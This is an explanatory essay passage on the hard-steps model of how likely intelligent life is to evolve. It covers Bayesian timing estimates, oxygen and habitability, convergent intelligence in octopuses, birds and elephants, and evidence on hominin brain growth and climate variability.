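Even the limit of one recent hard step depends on hard steps being permanent. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) model planets on which catastrophes can undo some of the steps. The vulnerable steps must then all happen before the next catastrophe, so they happen in quick succession on planets that complete them. If complex life is more fragile than simple life, hard steps will also come increasingly fast towards the present. Several of the major changes of the past 500 million years could then have been hard steps. For two hard steps to fit into six million years, something would have to undo the earlier one every few million years. Large asteroids do not hit the Earth that often, but the extinction of one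 small lineage might be enough to undo a step.

Evolutionary dead ends are a more serious problem, because they can make intelligence rare without affecting its timing. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that evolution can extend very few of them to human level. Whichever kind appears first occupies the available niches and prevents others from evolving. Most planets then never reach human-level intelligence, while the few with a suitable kind have the same history as if such nervous systems were easy to evolve. Engineers could also settle on a design that can't reach human level, though they can start again more easily than evolution can.

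### A Bayesian estimate

Carter's argument fixes the difficulty of the steps and estimates their number. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, do the reverse. They choose particular transitions and ask how long each would take on average. Their main example assumes that the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain so for another billion years. It has four transitions:

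- the origin of life, 3.8 billion years ago
- complex cells with nuclei (eukaryotes), 1.8 billion years ago
- sexual reproduction, 1.2 billion years ago
- human intelligence and language, at about the present.

The prior for the average waiting time of each transition is log-uniform, so every order of magnitude is equally likely. It spans 24 orders of magnitude, from about five minutes, roughly as fast as bacteria can divide, to 10¹⁹ years. An average between 1 and 10 billion years therefore has a probability of only about 4%. The prior thus builds in Carter's assumption that the timescales are unlikely to match.

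They then use the dates to update the prior. Because we could not have observed a failure, they divide the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the transitions happen while the Earth is habitable. Without this correction, the calculation makes it almost certain that all the transitions happen within 100 billion years. With it, very short waits are still unlikely, but the dates fit extremely long waits about as well as long ones.

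The table gives the probability that an Earth-like planet has more than a given chance of producing intelligence.

| Transitions included | More than 1 in 100 | More than 1 in 10¹² | More than 1 in 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence, before using the dates | 42% | 66% | 94% |
| Life and intelligence, after using the dates | 2.6% | 25% | 68% |
| All four, before using the dates | 18% | 39% | 71% |
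| All four, after using the dates | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |

With all four transitions, there is an 89% probability that the chance per planet is below 1 in 10²⁴, in which case we are probably the only civilisation in the observable universe. The optimistic view remains unlikely with different dates. If life began 4.2 billion years ago on a planet that was habitable 4.3 billion years ago, and sex appeared only 100 million years after eukaryotes, the 0.03% rises to only 0.27%.

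The prior matters much more. Since we can't use the dates to tell long waits from extremely long ones, raising the upper limit of 10¹⁹ years would make intelligence look even rarer without any new evidence, and lowering it would make intelligence look more common. To get a 50% probability that more than 1 in 100 planets succeed, you would have to assume in advance that none of the four transitions takes more than about 10 billion years on average. For more than 1 in 10, the limit would have to be about 4 billion years, and setting it there already assumes that none of the transitions is a hard step.

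Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such low limits are unreasonable, because a transition might require many unlikely things at once. If it needs one particular combination of *N* components that can each be in two states, the rate falls as 2⁻ᴺ. They compare this with a protein of 300 units, which could fold into more than 10²⁸⁵ shapes and would never find the right one by random search. Real proteins usually fold within seconds, because evolution has favoured sequences that guide the folding towards the right shape. No such process existed before life began, so life might have originated through a random search. This argument is less convincing for intelligence, since natural selection had been improving brains for hundreds of millions of years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that language might have needed a particular combination of mutations that were useless on their own, but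 note that some researchers think it evolved gradually, like the eye.

The result amounts to a more precise version of Carter's argument, with the same weak point. It gives someone good reason to think that intelligence is rare if they have no idea how long these transitions should take, but not if they have a plausible biological explanation for why each took about a billion years. Adopting SIA also reverses the conclusion.

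### Environments that became habitable late

Carter found it hard to think of any reason why our arrival would have been greatly delayed if intelligence were easy to evolve. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reply that Earth scientists can easily think of one, which is that the Earth was not habitable for humans for most of its history.

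The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotic cells, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The main reason for thinking them improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. But an easy step might also appear to have happened only once.

An innovation that seems unique may have evolved more than once, with evidence of the other occurrences since lost. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired chloroplasts by absorbing photosynthetic bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they found that the amoeba *Paulinella* had acquired photosynthesis in a very similar way about 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, while land plants have more than 500,000. If such a small group had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody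 would know it had existed. In 2006, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that supposedly unique innovations tend to be older than repeated ones, as you would expect if evidence is lost over time.

The first lineage to make a step may also prevent others from repeating it. Established photosynthesisers would outcompete any newcomers whose chemistry did not yet work well. Oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the conditions in which life began, so life could not easily start again, even if it started easily the first time.

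Even if the steps were easy, their timing needs an explanation, and Mills and colleagues mostly attribute it to oxygen. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Eukaryotes probably needed at most 0.4% of today's level, but humans need more than half of today's level, judging by the altitude of the highest permanent settlements. The atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of the Earth's history. On this view, humans arrived fairly soon after the Earth became suitable for them.

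A late start also makes it less likely that there were many hard steps. If the relevant period began 400 million years ago and will last another billion years, we are 29% of the way through it. Among planets where intelligence evolves within such a period, the share where it evolves at least as early as it did here would be 29% with one hard step during it, 8% with two and 2% with three.

Carter had considered the oxygen objection in 2007. He agreed that if astrophysical causes had kept oxygen low until the last billion years, his estimate would fall back to one or two hard steps. But he thought it more likely that life itself had controlled the oxygen level, in which case the rise of oxygen could be a hard step or a consequence of one. Mills and colleagues think that oxygen would accumulate almost inevitably after photosynthesis began, but they admit that this is uncertain. If they are wrong,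 there would be geological hard steps instead of biological ones.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried a model in which the last two transitions were impossible until there was enough oxygen. This made fast transitions more plausible, but they still found a probability of more than 60% that the chance of intelligence was below 1 in 10¹². As before, this result depends heavily on a prior that allows waits of up to 10¹⁹ years.

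Hanson replied to Mills and colleagues in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which he updated after their paper was published in February 2025. He grants that any one of the steps might have happened only once the environment was right. But he objects that Mills and colleagues do not explain why the steps are roughly evenly spaced, or why the gaps are about as long as the time the Earth has left. The hard-step model predicts both. He adds that if none of the steps so far was hard, something else must explain why we see no alien civilisations. It might be what he calls a "try-once" step, in which a system settles into one of several states and stays there for ever, as in the dead ends that Shulman and Bostrom describe.

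The even spacing is weaker evidence than it sounds. The gaps between the five candidates average about 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. But there are only four gaps, and the people who drew up the lists knew the dates. The lists also differ. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count eukaryotes and sex as separate transitions, for example, while Mills and colleagues treat them as one because the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes already reproduced sexually. The match with the time left is harder to arrange by choosing candidates, but it is a single coincidence, and estimates of the time left vary by a factor of about two.

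Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-step model, but the alternative they propose may be testable by astronomers. If there were no hard steps, many Earth-like planets should have oxygen in their atmospheres, with more of it on older planets. If the origin of life was hard, signs of any life should be rare. Finding simple life on many planets without oxygen would suggest that photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was a hard step. None of these observations would show whether the later step to human intelligence was hard. Astronomers would need to find signs of technology to test that.

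Red dwarfs are small stars that last about a trillion years. In the hard-step model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps grows as *T*ⁿ, where *T* is the time available, so planets around red dwarfs should produce between ten thousand and ten billion times as many civilisations as planets with Earth's habitable period, if they are otherwise equally suitable. Our orbiting a yellow star would then be surprising, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that some other factor, such as violent flares, makes red dwarfs much less habitable.

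### Why humans have no rivals

*Homo sapiens* is the candidate that matters most for the evolutionary argument, and its uniqueness is especially easy to explain without assuming that it was unlikely to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first species to develop human-level intelligence may prevent any others from doing so. Humans have driven many species to extinction and taken over the niche of the dominant tool-user. If so, most civilisations would find no other intelligent species on their planet, even if intelligence evolves easily from animals like apes or crows.

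This might not happen if most intelligent species lacked the means to build technology, although most of the cleverest animals can use tools. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among hominins or other primates, and that our ancestors may have eliminated the others. Researchers still disagree about whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Neanderthals were also so closely related to us that they would be weak evidence that intelligence can evolve from a very different starting point.

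Pre-emption explains why no rival has appeared since humans did, but not why none appeared sooner. According to Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, some animals have been large enough to carry a human-sized brain for hundreds of millions of years. If the last stage had been very easy, one of them would probably have developed a civilisation long before us.

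## Intelligence in octopuses, birds and elephants

Several kinds of animal outside the human line are clever, although none built a civilisation. Under SSA, they are evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve, just as bats are evidence about echolocation, because civilisations could exist without them. If abilities like a crow's evolved on only one in a million planets with simple nervous systems, only about one civilisation in a million would find them outside its own ancestry. We find them in crows, so they probably evolve more often than that.

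Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages. It is evidence only about what happened after the lineages split, because whatever they inherited from a common ancestor may have evolved once, by luck. Lineages that split earlier therefore provide evidence about more of the steps that led to intelligence.

### Tests of animal intelligence

Of these animals, octopuses are the most distantly related to us. Shulman and Bostrom describe our last common ancestor, which lived at least 560 million years ago, as a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. In *Observational Learning in Octopus vulgaris* (1992), Fiorito and Scotto trained some octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one, while untrained octopuses watched from the next tank. When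 the watchers were given both balls, they usually attacked the colour they had seen attacked, even without a reward. Watching may only have drawn their attention to one ball, but even that is surprising in an animal that lives alone. Finn, Tregenza and Norman reported in 2009 that wild octopuses in Indonesia carry coconut shell halves and later shelter inside them. The shells are awkward to carry and give no protection on the way, so the octopuses benefit only later.

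Corvids, the family of crows and ravens, last shared an ancestor with us about 300 million years ago. In *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (2002), Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik put a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube and gave a captive crow called Betty a straight piece of wire. She had not been trained to bend wire, but in nine of ten valid trials she bent it into a hook and lifted the bucket out. Researchers later saw other crows of her species bend twigs while making ordinary tools, so Betty may have been adapting a habit. But rooks, which don't use tools in the wild, also made wire hooks when Bird and Emery tested them in 2009.

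Our last common ancestor with elephants lived only about 100 million years ago. In *Elephants know when they need a helping trunk in a cooperative task* (2011), Plotnik and colleagues placed food on a sliding table with a rope running around it. Two elephants had to pull both ends at the same time, because the rope slipped out if only one pulled. Elephants released early learned to wait up to 45 seconds for their partner, and they mostly did not pull when the partner couldn't reach the other end. In an earlier experiment, Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss painted a white cross on the foreheads of three elephants and gave them a large mirror. One repeatedly touched the cross, which she could see only in the mirror.

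A review that Shulman and Bostrom cite ranks elephants with the non-human great apes in intelligence. The ancestor we share with elephants already had a mammal's brain, which weakens this as evidence that intelligence evolved independently. Birds are better evidence, but only if they did not also inherit the relevant circuits from an ancestor they share with us.

### Whether birds and mammals evolved complex circuits separately

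All vertebrates have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, much of it becomes the neocortex, a sheet of six layers of neurons that people use for language and reasoning. In birds, the pallium consists mainly of clusters of neurons rather than a six-layered sheet, with many of them in a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR).

Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* recounts how this difference led anatomists a century ago to think that birds acted mostly by reflex. In the 1960s, Harvey Karten traced the connections in bird brains and found circuits much like those of the neocortex. One group of neurons receives signals from the senses, another combines them, and another sends the result to the rest of the brain. Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor, a lizard-like animal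 that lived about 320 million years ago. Decades later, Luis Puelles compared embryos, found that the DVR and the neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, mice and geckos. At early, middle and late stages of neuron formation, they injected chick and gecko embryos with a chemical that dividing cells absorb. The chemical marked the neurons formed at each stage, and the team compared their order with the known order in mice.

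In the mouse neocortex, output neurons form before the neurons that receive sensory signals, and many of the neurons that combine signals form last. In the chick's DVR, the receiving neurons form first, and the last neurons to form there are not part of the circuit. Birds also have a hyperpallium, which grows from the same part of the embryo as the neocortex and has a similar circuit, but its neurons formed in no particular order. Geckos seemed to have one circuit that forms in a bird-like order and another that forms in a more mammal-like order, but this finding comes from only eight embryos.

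Rueda-Alaña and colleagues then measured which genes were active in early-forming neurons from chicks and mice, using more than 3,000 from each species, and grouped the combined cells by similarity. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, formed four groups, each with many cells from both species. Excitatory neurons, which carry signals through the circuit, formed six groups, and in four of those more than 85% of the cells came from one species.

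In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) profiled cells from the whole chicken pallium, about 92,000 from adults and 142,000 from embryos at eight stages between days 6 and 19 of the three weeks before hatching. They compared the adult cells with those of mice and lizards. Nearly all the inhibitory types clearly matched types in mice, as did many excitatory types in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Most other excitatory types had diverged. They also found that neurons from two different parts of the chick embryo can become almost indistinguishable in the adult. This weakens Karten's inference, because similar adult neurons need not have a common origin even within one bird.

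In the third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) examined the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in particular cells. They trained neural networks to identify a cell's type from these stretches in mice or humans, then gave them chicken DNA. The networks matched most non-neuronal cell types almost one to one. Excitatory neurons had diverged more than other cells, but some similarities remained. Neurons from the deep layers of the neocortex were most like those in the mesopallium, a part of the bird pallium, and neurons from the upper layers were most like those in two other parts.

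The evidence for separate evolution is good but not conclusive. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that a circuit inherited from a common ancestor would still develop as it did in that ancestor. They support this with the cerebellum, whose neurons form in the same order across these groups, but evolution can change how a structure develops without replacing it. Experts interviewed by Quanta Magazine disagreed about whether the results favoured Karten or Puelles. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), co-author Marco Grillo compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison also shows the limits of the claim, because birds and bats evolved wings separately but from forelimbs that both had inherited.

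These studies examined sensory circuits in species not considered especially clever. They make it less likely that evolving such circuits took extraordinary luck once an animal had a simple pallium. Evidence that reasoning evolved separately in crows still comes mainly from their behaviour and from how much less reasoning most birds and reptiles show.

### What convergence could still hide

Shulman and Bostrom warn that similar behaviour can come from different algorithms, some of which may be impossible to extend to human level. A chess program beats people at chess, but its methods are of little use for anything else. Crows and octopuses can do many more things, so the comparison slightly understates their abilities. But no bird or octopus has come close to human ability, and a design that works well in a small brain may work badly in a large one.

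The common ancestors could also have been lucky. Octopuses, crows and people all have neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. Some biologists now dispute this. In 2014, Leonid Moroz and colleagues argued that comb jellies, which are simple marine animals, evolved neurons independently. They noted that comb jellies lack many of the genes other animals use to build neurons. If they are right, neurons are probably not very hard to evolve, though comb jellies never developed anything like a brain.

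A less visible inherited trait would be harder to rule out. Eyes evolved many times with different structures, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which their common ancestor already had. Similarly, some obscure feature of the worm-like ancestor might have made intelligence possible in all its descendants. Engineers could have trouble reproducing that feature if it were a property of neurons that current models leave out.

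All these animals also evolved on the same planet, so they are not fully independent trials. If the Earth's geology or its position in the Solar System was unusually favourable, all of them benefited. Shulman and Bostrom think this matters less for AI, since a programmer does not need a stable climate or protection from meteors.

Convergent evolution also cannot show that human intelligence was easy to evolve from intelligence like that of crows or elephants, because no surviving lineage except ours has done it. Humans may have prevented other species from doing so, but that would only explain why the evidence is missing.

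### From apes to people

Researchers don't agree on what separates human thinking from that of other apes. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that evolution gradually increased how much information our brains can process and share between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They argue that this improved all our mental abilities, and that no single special ability sets humans apart.

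Small increases of this kind can produce abilities that look entirely new. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of recognising the pattern ABAB, which requires remembering at least four items. An animal that can hold only three will fail however long it practises. The number of possible patterns also grows quickly with memory. Two kinds of item can form 8 sequences of length three but 128 of length seven.

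According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon and Piantadosi reviewed results from simple tasks and found that people did better in virtually all of them, including remembering images, solving analogies and keeping track of social relationships. They argue that this general advantage makes the evidence for special human abilities hard to interpret. A chimpanzee that fails a test of whether it understands another's beliefs may lack the concept, or it may be unable to keep track of who saw what.

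Some evidence fits this account less well. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann and colleagues gave a long series of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at tasks about space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning from others and understanding their intentions. If the children's advantage were general, it should have appeared in both kinds of task. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that the social tasks placed heavier demands on memory, or that the children's general capacity was not yet well developed.

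Capacity also can't just mean the number of neurons. In 2014, Mortensen and colleagues estimated that long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, roughly twice the usual estimates for humans.

Robert Berwick, a computer scientist, and Noam Chomsky, a linguist, defend the opposite view in *Why Only Us* (2016). They think humans are distinguished by an operation they call Merge, which combines two items into a unit that can itself be combined again. "The" and "apple" make "the apple", which combines with "ate" to make "ate the apple", and so on without limit. Sentences built this way have a structure that word order does not show. In "Can eagles that fly swim?", for example, "can" belongs with "swim", although "fly" is closer. Children apply such rules without being taught them. Nim, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised with sign language in the 1970s, learned about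 125 signs but never seemed to combine them by rules.

Berwick and Chomsky think there was no halfway version of Merge, because a creature either can repeat the operation indefinitely or cannot. They infer that it appeared suddenly in one person through a small change to the brain, after modern humans had evolved and before they spread out of Africa. The first person with Merge would have had nobody to talk to in the new way, so Berwick and Chomsky suggest that it was originally useful for thinking.

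The argument from the lack of a halfway version is weak. People struggle with sentences like "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", although the rules of grammar allow them. Even if a rule has no limit, memory limits how much of it anyone can use, so creatures with less memory could still have benefited from using it a little. De Boer and colleagues tested the single-mutation idea mathematically in *Evolutionary dynamics do not motivate a single-mutant theory of human language* (2020). They found that although a mutation with a very large benefit is more likely to spread once it exists, such mutations are so rare that a moderate number of smaller changes is a more likely explanation.

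If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, a series of small improvements led from apes to people, much as in Non-hard Intelligence. An engineer who had built something as clever as an ape could then hope to reach human level mostly by making it larger. Other clever animals may have stopped short because the drawbacks of a larger brain outweighed the benefits. Whether that is so depends on what drove brain growth in hominins.

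Berwick and Chomsky's view need not make human intelligence a hard step, because a single small mutation is not especially improbable. Suppose that Merge required one particular change to one letter of DNA. At human mutation rates, this would happen about once every 300,000 years in a breeding population of 10,000. Most new mutations, even useful ones, die out by chance. If the change gave its carriers a 1% advantage, about one occurrence in 50 would spread, so the expected wait would be around 15 million years, far less than the billions of years that would make it a hard step. The wait could be vastly longer if Merge needed several changes that were useless separately, or a brain that was already unusual in other ways.

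Even if Merge was hard to evolve, it need not be hard to engineer. Since the 1950s, programmers have written procedures that build nested structures, but those programs were not intelligent. It may be harder to connect such a procedure to a large store of concepts and knowledge about the world, at least some of which apes seem to have had already.

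## Changing environments and the growth of the hominin brain

A larger brain takes energy to grow and run, so natural selection favours one only if the benefit of the extra ability outweighs the energy it uses. One long-standing explanation for why the benefit was large enough in hominins (members of the human lineage since it split from that of chimpanzees) is that they lived in places that kept changing. If so, an unstable environment was one of the things needed for human intelligence to evolve. Many planets probably have one, and a simulation could easily include one.

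### What makes an environment complex

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gave the best-known statement of the general idea in his 1996 book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*. He argues that the function of cognition is to enable an animal to deal with environmental complexity. He calls an environment complex if it can be in many different states, and the complexity that matters to an animal is in the things that affect its survival.

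This covers at least three things:

- variety in space, such as forest, grassland and swamp within a day's walk
- change over time, which may be as regular as the seasons or as slow as the ice ages
- unpredictability, meaning change that earlier conditions give little warning of.

Different kinds of climate variation can have different effects. In *Climate seasonality and predictability during the middle stone age*, Timbrell, Clark and colleagues (2025) compared African sites that early *Homo sapiens* occupied between about 330,000 and 25,000 years ago. They separated the slow drift in each site's climate from the random fluctuations around it. They argue that specialised tools are worth making only where people can learn what to expect, and that where conditions are unpredictable, people do better with a few general-purpose tools that do each job moderately well.

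A brain that adjusts behavior to conditions gives an animal a net benefit only where conditions vary and the animal can find usable clues about them. Suppose a valley is wet in half of all years and dry in the rest, and an animal gets one unit of food if it forages in the right way for the year and none otherwise. An animal that always forages as if the year were wet averages 0.5 units. Another reads the signs of a wet or dry year correctly 80% of the time but uses 0.1 units to run its brain, so it averages 0.7. If the signs were so poor that it read them correctly only 55% of the time, it would average 0.45 and do worse than the first animal. Even with 80% accuracy, it would do worse in a valley that is wet nine years in ten, where the first animal would average 0.9.

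### How the hominin brain grew

Brain size in the human lineage tripled over four million years, according to *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024). This could have happened because brains grew within each lineage, new species with larger brains appeared, or species with smaller brains died out. The biologist Andrew Du compares these possibilities to the options of a football coach who wants bigger players and can send the current ones to the gym, recruit larger ones or cut the smallest (George Washington University, *Brain size of human ancestors evolved gradually over 3 million years*).

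In *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, Du, Zipkin and colleagues measured how much of the increase in brain size between 3.2 and 0.5 million years ago came from growth within lineages and how much from species appearing or disappearing. They divided the fossil skulls into periods of 300,000 years. To find the growth within lineages, they compared the average brain volumes of lineages present in two successive periods, and they attributed the rest of the change to the other process. Growth within lineages accounted for 88% of the trend when they sorted the skulls into a small number of species, and 64% when they recognised more.

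The growth was slower than steady selection would have produced. From studies of living populations, Du and colleagues took 0.28 as a typical strength of selection and 0.006% as a measure of how readily human brain size responds to it. Over the 11,110 generations in 300,000 years, brain size would then increase by a factor of

(1 + 0.00006 × 0.28)¹¹¹¹⁰ ≈ 1.2.

Growth within lineages fell short of this in every period except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. Du and colleagues infer that selection for larger brains came in bursts, separated by times when brain size stayed the same or drifted at random.

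In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues used 285 skulls and took body size into account. They found that brains grew within species, and grew faster in later species such as Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. They argue that this rules out a single constant pressure acting on all hominins.

Some researchers don't see a steady trend. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) found two phases of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, each after a long phase with little change. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues that brain size stayed the same remarkably often, which we would not expect if social or other processes within species had governed the trend. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers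 assign skulls to species, as the gap between 64% and 88% shows.

On any of these readings, brains grew by many small amounts over a very long time, so their growth is hard to explain by one lucky mutation. But this applies only to size, and a change in wiring that made language possible, such as the one Berwick and Chomsky propose, might not have affected the volume of the skull.

### Variability selection

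In the 1990s Richard Potts, a palaeoanthropologist at the Smithsonian Institution, proposed that hominins evolved to cope with instability itself, rather than with any one habitat such as dry grassland. He calls this variability selection. It works in four steps:

1. Over the past several million years, the swings between wetter and drier climates became larger.
2. While one kind of climate lasted, selection favoured animals that specialised in the habitats it produced.
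3. When the climate reversed, those habitats shrank and many of the specialists died out.
4. Animals with flexible behaviour were seldom the best adapted to any one phase, but they got through all of them. After many reversals, the genes behind that flexibility had become common.

A specialist population can lose to a flexible one in the long run even if its average growth rate is higher. Suppose the specialist population grows by 50% in each wet phase and shrinks by 40% in each dry one, while the flexible population grows by 2% in both. The specialist's average growth per phase is 5%, more than twice as high. But growth compounds, so over a cycle of one wet and one dry phase, the specialist population is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 and the flexible one by 1.02 × 1.02 ≈ 1.04. After ten cycles, the specialist population has fallen to about a third of its original size, and the flexible one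 has grown by almost half.

A large brain is one source of flexibility, since an animal that can learn may find new food when the old food disappears. The hypothesis therefore predicts that large brains evolve during or soon after periods of unusual instability.

### Evidence from lake beds

The best records of ancient African climates come from mud that builds up in layers at the bottom of lakes. *Increased ecological resource variability during a critical transition in hominin evolution* (Potts, Dommain and colleagues, 2020) describes a 139-metre core that the team drilled in the Koora basin in southern Kenya. The core covers about 1.08 million to 83,000 years ago. The team dated it mainly from 22 layers of volcanic ash, using the known rate at which potassium in the ash decays into argon. They then used a statistical model to estimate the age of the mud between those layers.

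The team inferred past conditions from several kinds of evidence. Different species of diatoms, algae with glassy shells, prefer fresh or salty, deep or shallow water. Buried soils mark the times when the lake dried up. Trees and grasses leave differently shaped grains of silica, and the carbon in their leaf wax also differs.

Until about 470,000 years ago, the basin nearly always held fresh water. Nine dry episodes took up only about 5% of the 530,000 years before that. Then the lake dried out for about 5,000 years and was shallow and salty for more than 60,000. From about 400,000 years ago, the vegetation also switched rapidly between woodland and grassland.

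The tools come from Olorgesailie, about 24 km to the north. The older ones are mostly handaxes and other large tools, known as Acheulean, and nearly all their stone came from within 5 km. By 320,000 years ago, people there were making the smaller and more varied tools of the Middle Stone Age. They also used pigments and obtained obsidian, a volcanic glass, from 25 to 95 km away. Potts and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour took hold between 400,000 and 320,000 years ago because it helped people cope with less predictable resources. Modern hunter-gatherers also tend to put effort into technology and alliances with distant groups where food is unreliable.

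The timing matches less closely than this suggests. Erosion has removed the layers at Olorgesailie from between about 500,000 and 320,000 years ago. The core fills that gap in the environmental record but not in the tool record so, judging by the tools, people could have changed their behaviour 450,000 years ago, before the vegetation became unstable.

Climate was also only part of the cause. Regular changes in the Earth's orbit, which drive many of Africa's wet and dry cycles, account for only 11–17% of the variation in the core. Potts and colleagues attribute much of the instability to earthquakes and volcanic activity, which broke the region into small basins that responded differently to rain. Another core, from less than 20 km away, seems to show the land steadily drying out instead. Potts and colleagues limit their explanation to southern Kenya and do not claim that the Middle Stone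 Age began there.

A second long record comes from Chew Bahir, a dry lake bed about 700 km further north in Ethiopia. Foerster, Asrat and colleagues (2022), in *Pleistocene climate variability in eastern Africa influenced hominin evolution*, used cores about 280 metres long that go back 620,000 years. As the lake shrank, its water became saltier and its clay took up more potassium, so high potassium indicates a dry period. They divided the potassium level by the zirconium level to correct for sediment washed in from the surrounding land. The colour of the mud provides a check, since mud from wet periods is blue-green and mud from dry periods is reddish brown.

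Foerster and colleagues divided the record into 13 episodes and compared their dates with those of tools and fossils from the wider region. The climate was mostly wet and stable until about 275,000 years ago, with some abrupt interruptions. It then swung more strongly, in cycles of about 20,000 years. The earliest known Middle Stone Age tools in Ethiopia are about 279,000 years old, and the oldest *Homo sapiens* fossils in eastern Africa are at least 233,000 years old, give or take 22,000. Some later swings took less than a thousand years, which is too fast for genetic change in a species that reproduces as slowly as ours. Foerster and colleagues suggest that people adapted to these faster swings through learning and culture.

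They also suggest that long stable periods provided good conditions for hominins, and that interruptions to these periods isolated populations, which then became more diverse. This is plausible, but it gives both stability and instability a role in human evolution, so almost any climate record would fit it.

Neither core is direct evidence about brain size. The only hominin remains of the right age from southern Kenya are some teeth and part of a thigh bone. The timing also does not fit well. Gingerich's second phase of brain growth began about 700,000 years ago, but the Koora basin stayed fairly stable for another 230,000 years and Chew Bahir for most of the next 425,000. Two lakes can't represent everywhere hominins lived, but their records suggest that much of the growth happened before the environment became unstable.

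The first phase of growth fits the hypothesis better. According to *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses*, the largest jump in brain size, about 80%, came around 1.9 million years ago, when short-lived lakes covered more of the East African Rift than at any other time. But later growth coincided with fewer lakes and a drier climate, and a match that rests on one large jump could easily be a coincidence.

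A changing climate also does not necessarily change the available food. At Olduvai in Tanzania, *Biomarker δ13C values record consistent savanna vegetation and variable alkalinity* reports that the balance of plant types stayed stable for about 40,000 years through wet and dry climate cycles. Other hominins in the same area did face changing habitats, and they managed with very simple tools. *Earliest Olduvai hominins exploited unstable environments ~ 2 million years ago* (Mercader, Akuku and colleagues, 2021) describes 565 excavated stone artefacts left over 235,000 years. The surroundings changed from fern meadows to woodland, lakeside palm groves and very dry steppe, but the toolmakers kept to the same basic methods. Hominins could evidently live in varied and unstable places before most of the growth in brain size.

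### Comparing fossils with past climates

Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021), in *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, tested the idea using 166 estimates of brain size and 204 of body size from fossils of the past million years. For each fossil, they used a fast approximation of a global climate model to estimate the temperature, rainfall and plant growth at that place and date. They measured long-term variability by how much each of these had varied over 10,000 years.

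They compared four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Where brains should be larger | Result for brain size |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | Cold, dry or unproductive places | Larger in unproductive places, but in only one of three groups |
| Constraints | Places with plenty of food | No support |
| Variability | Places where conditions varied over thousands of years | No support, and the opposite for rainfall |
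| Consistency | Places where conditions stayed the same | Supported for rainfall only |

Will and colleagues divided the fossils into *Homo sapiens*, Neanderthals and "Mid-Pleistocene *Homo*", a label for older African and European fossils. Their baseline model gave each group its own average size. They then added one climate variable at a time and checked whether it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. They repeated this 1,000 times, each time choosing different dates and climate values within the range of uncertainty and keeping only one fossil per place and date.

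People were clearly heavier in colder climates, by about 0.87% for each degree. At that rate, someone weighing 60 kg would be about 1 kg heavier in a climate two degrees colder. Temperature explained about 15% of the variation in body size, three times as much as the differences between the groups did.

For brain size, the differences between the groups explained 47% of the variation, and climate added little. Brains were larger where rainfall had been more stable over thousands of years, the opposite of what variability selection would suggest. Including rainfall stability improved the fit in 78% of the repetitions but explained only about 5% more of the variation. Will and colleagues think large brains could evolve in unstable places, but that populations whose brains needed so much energy then died out when food became scarce.

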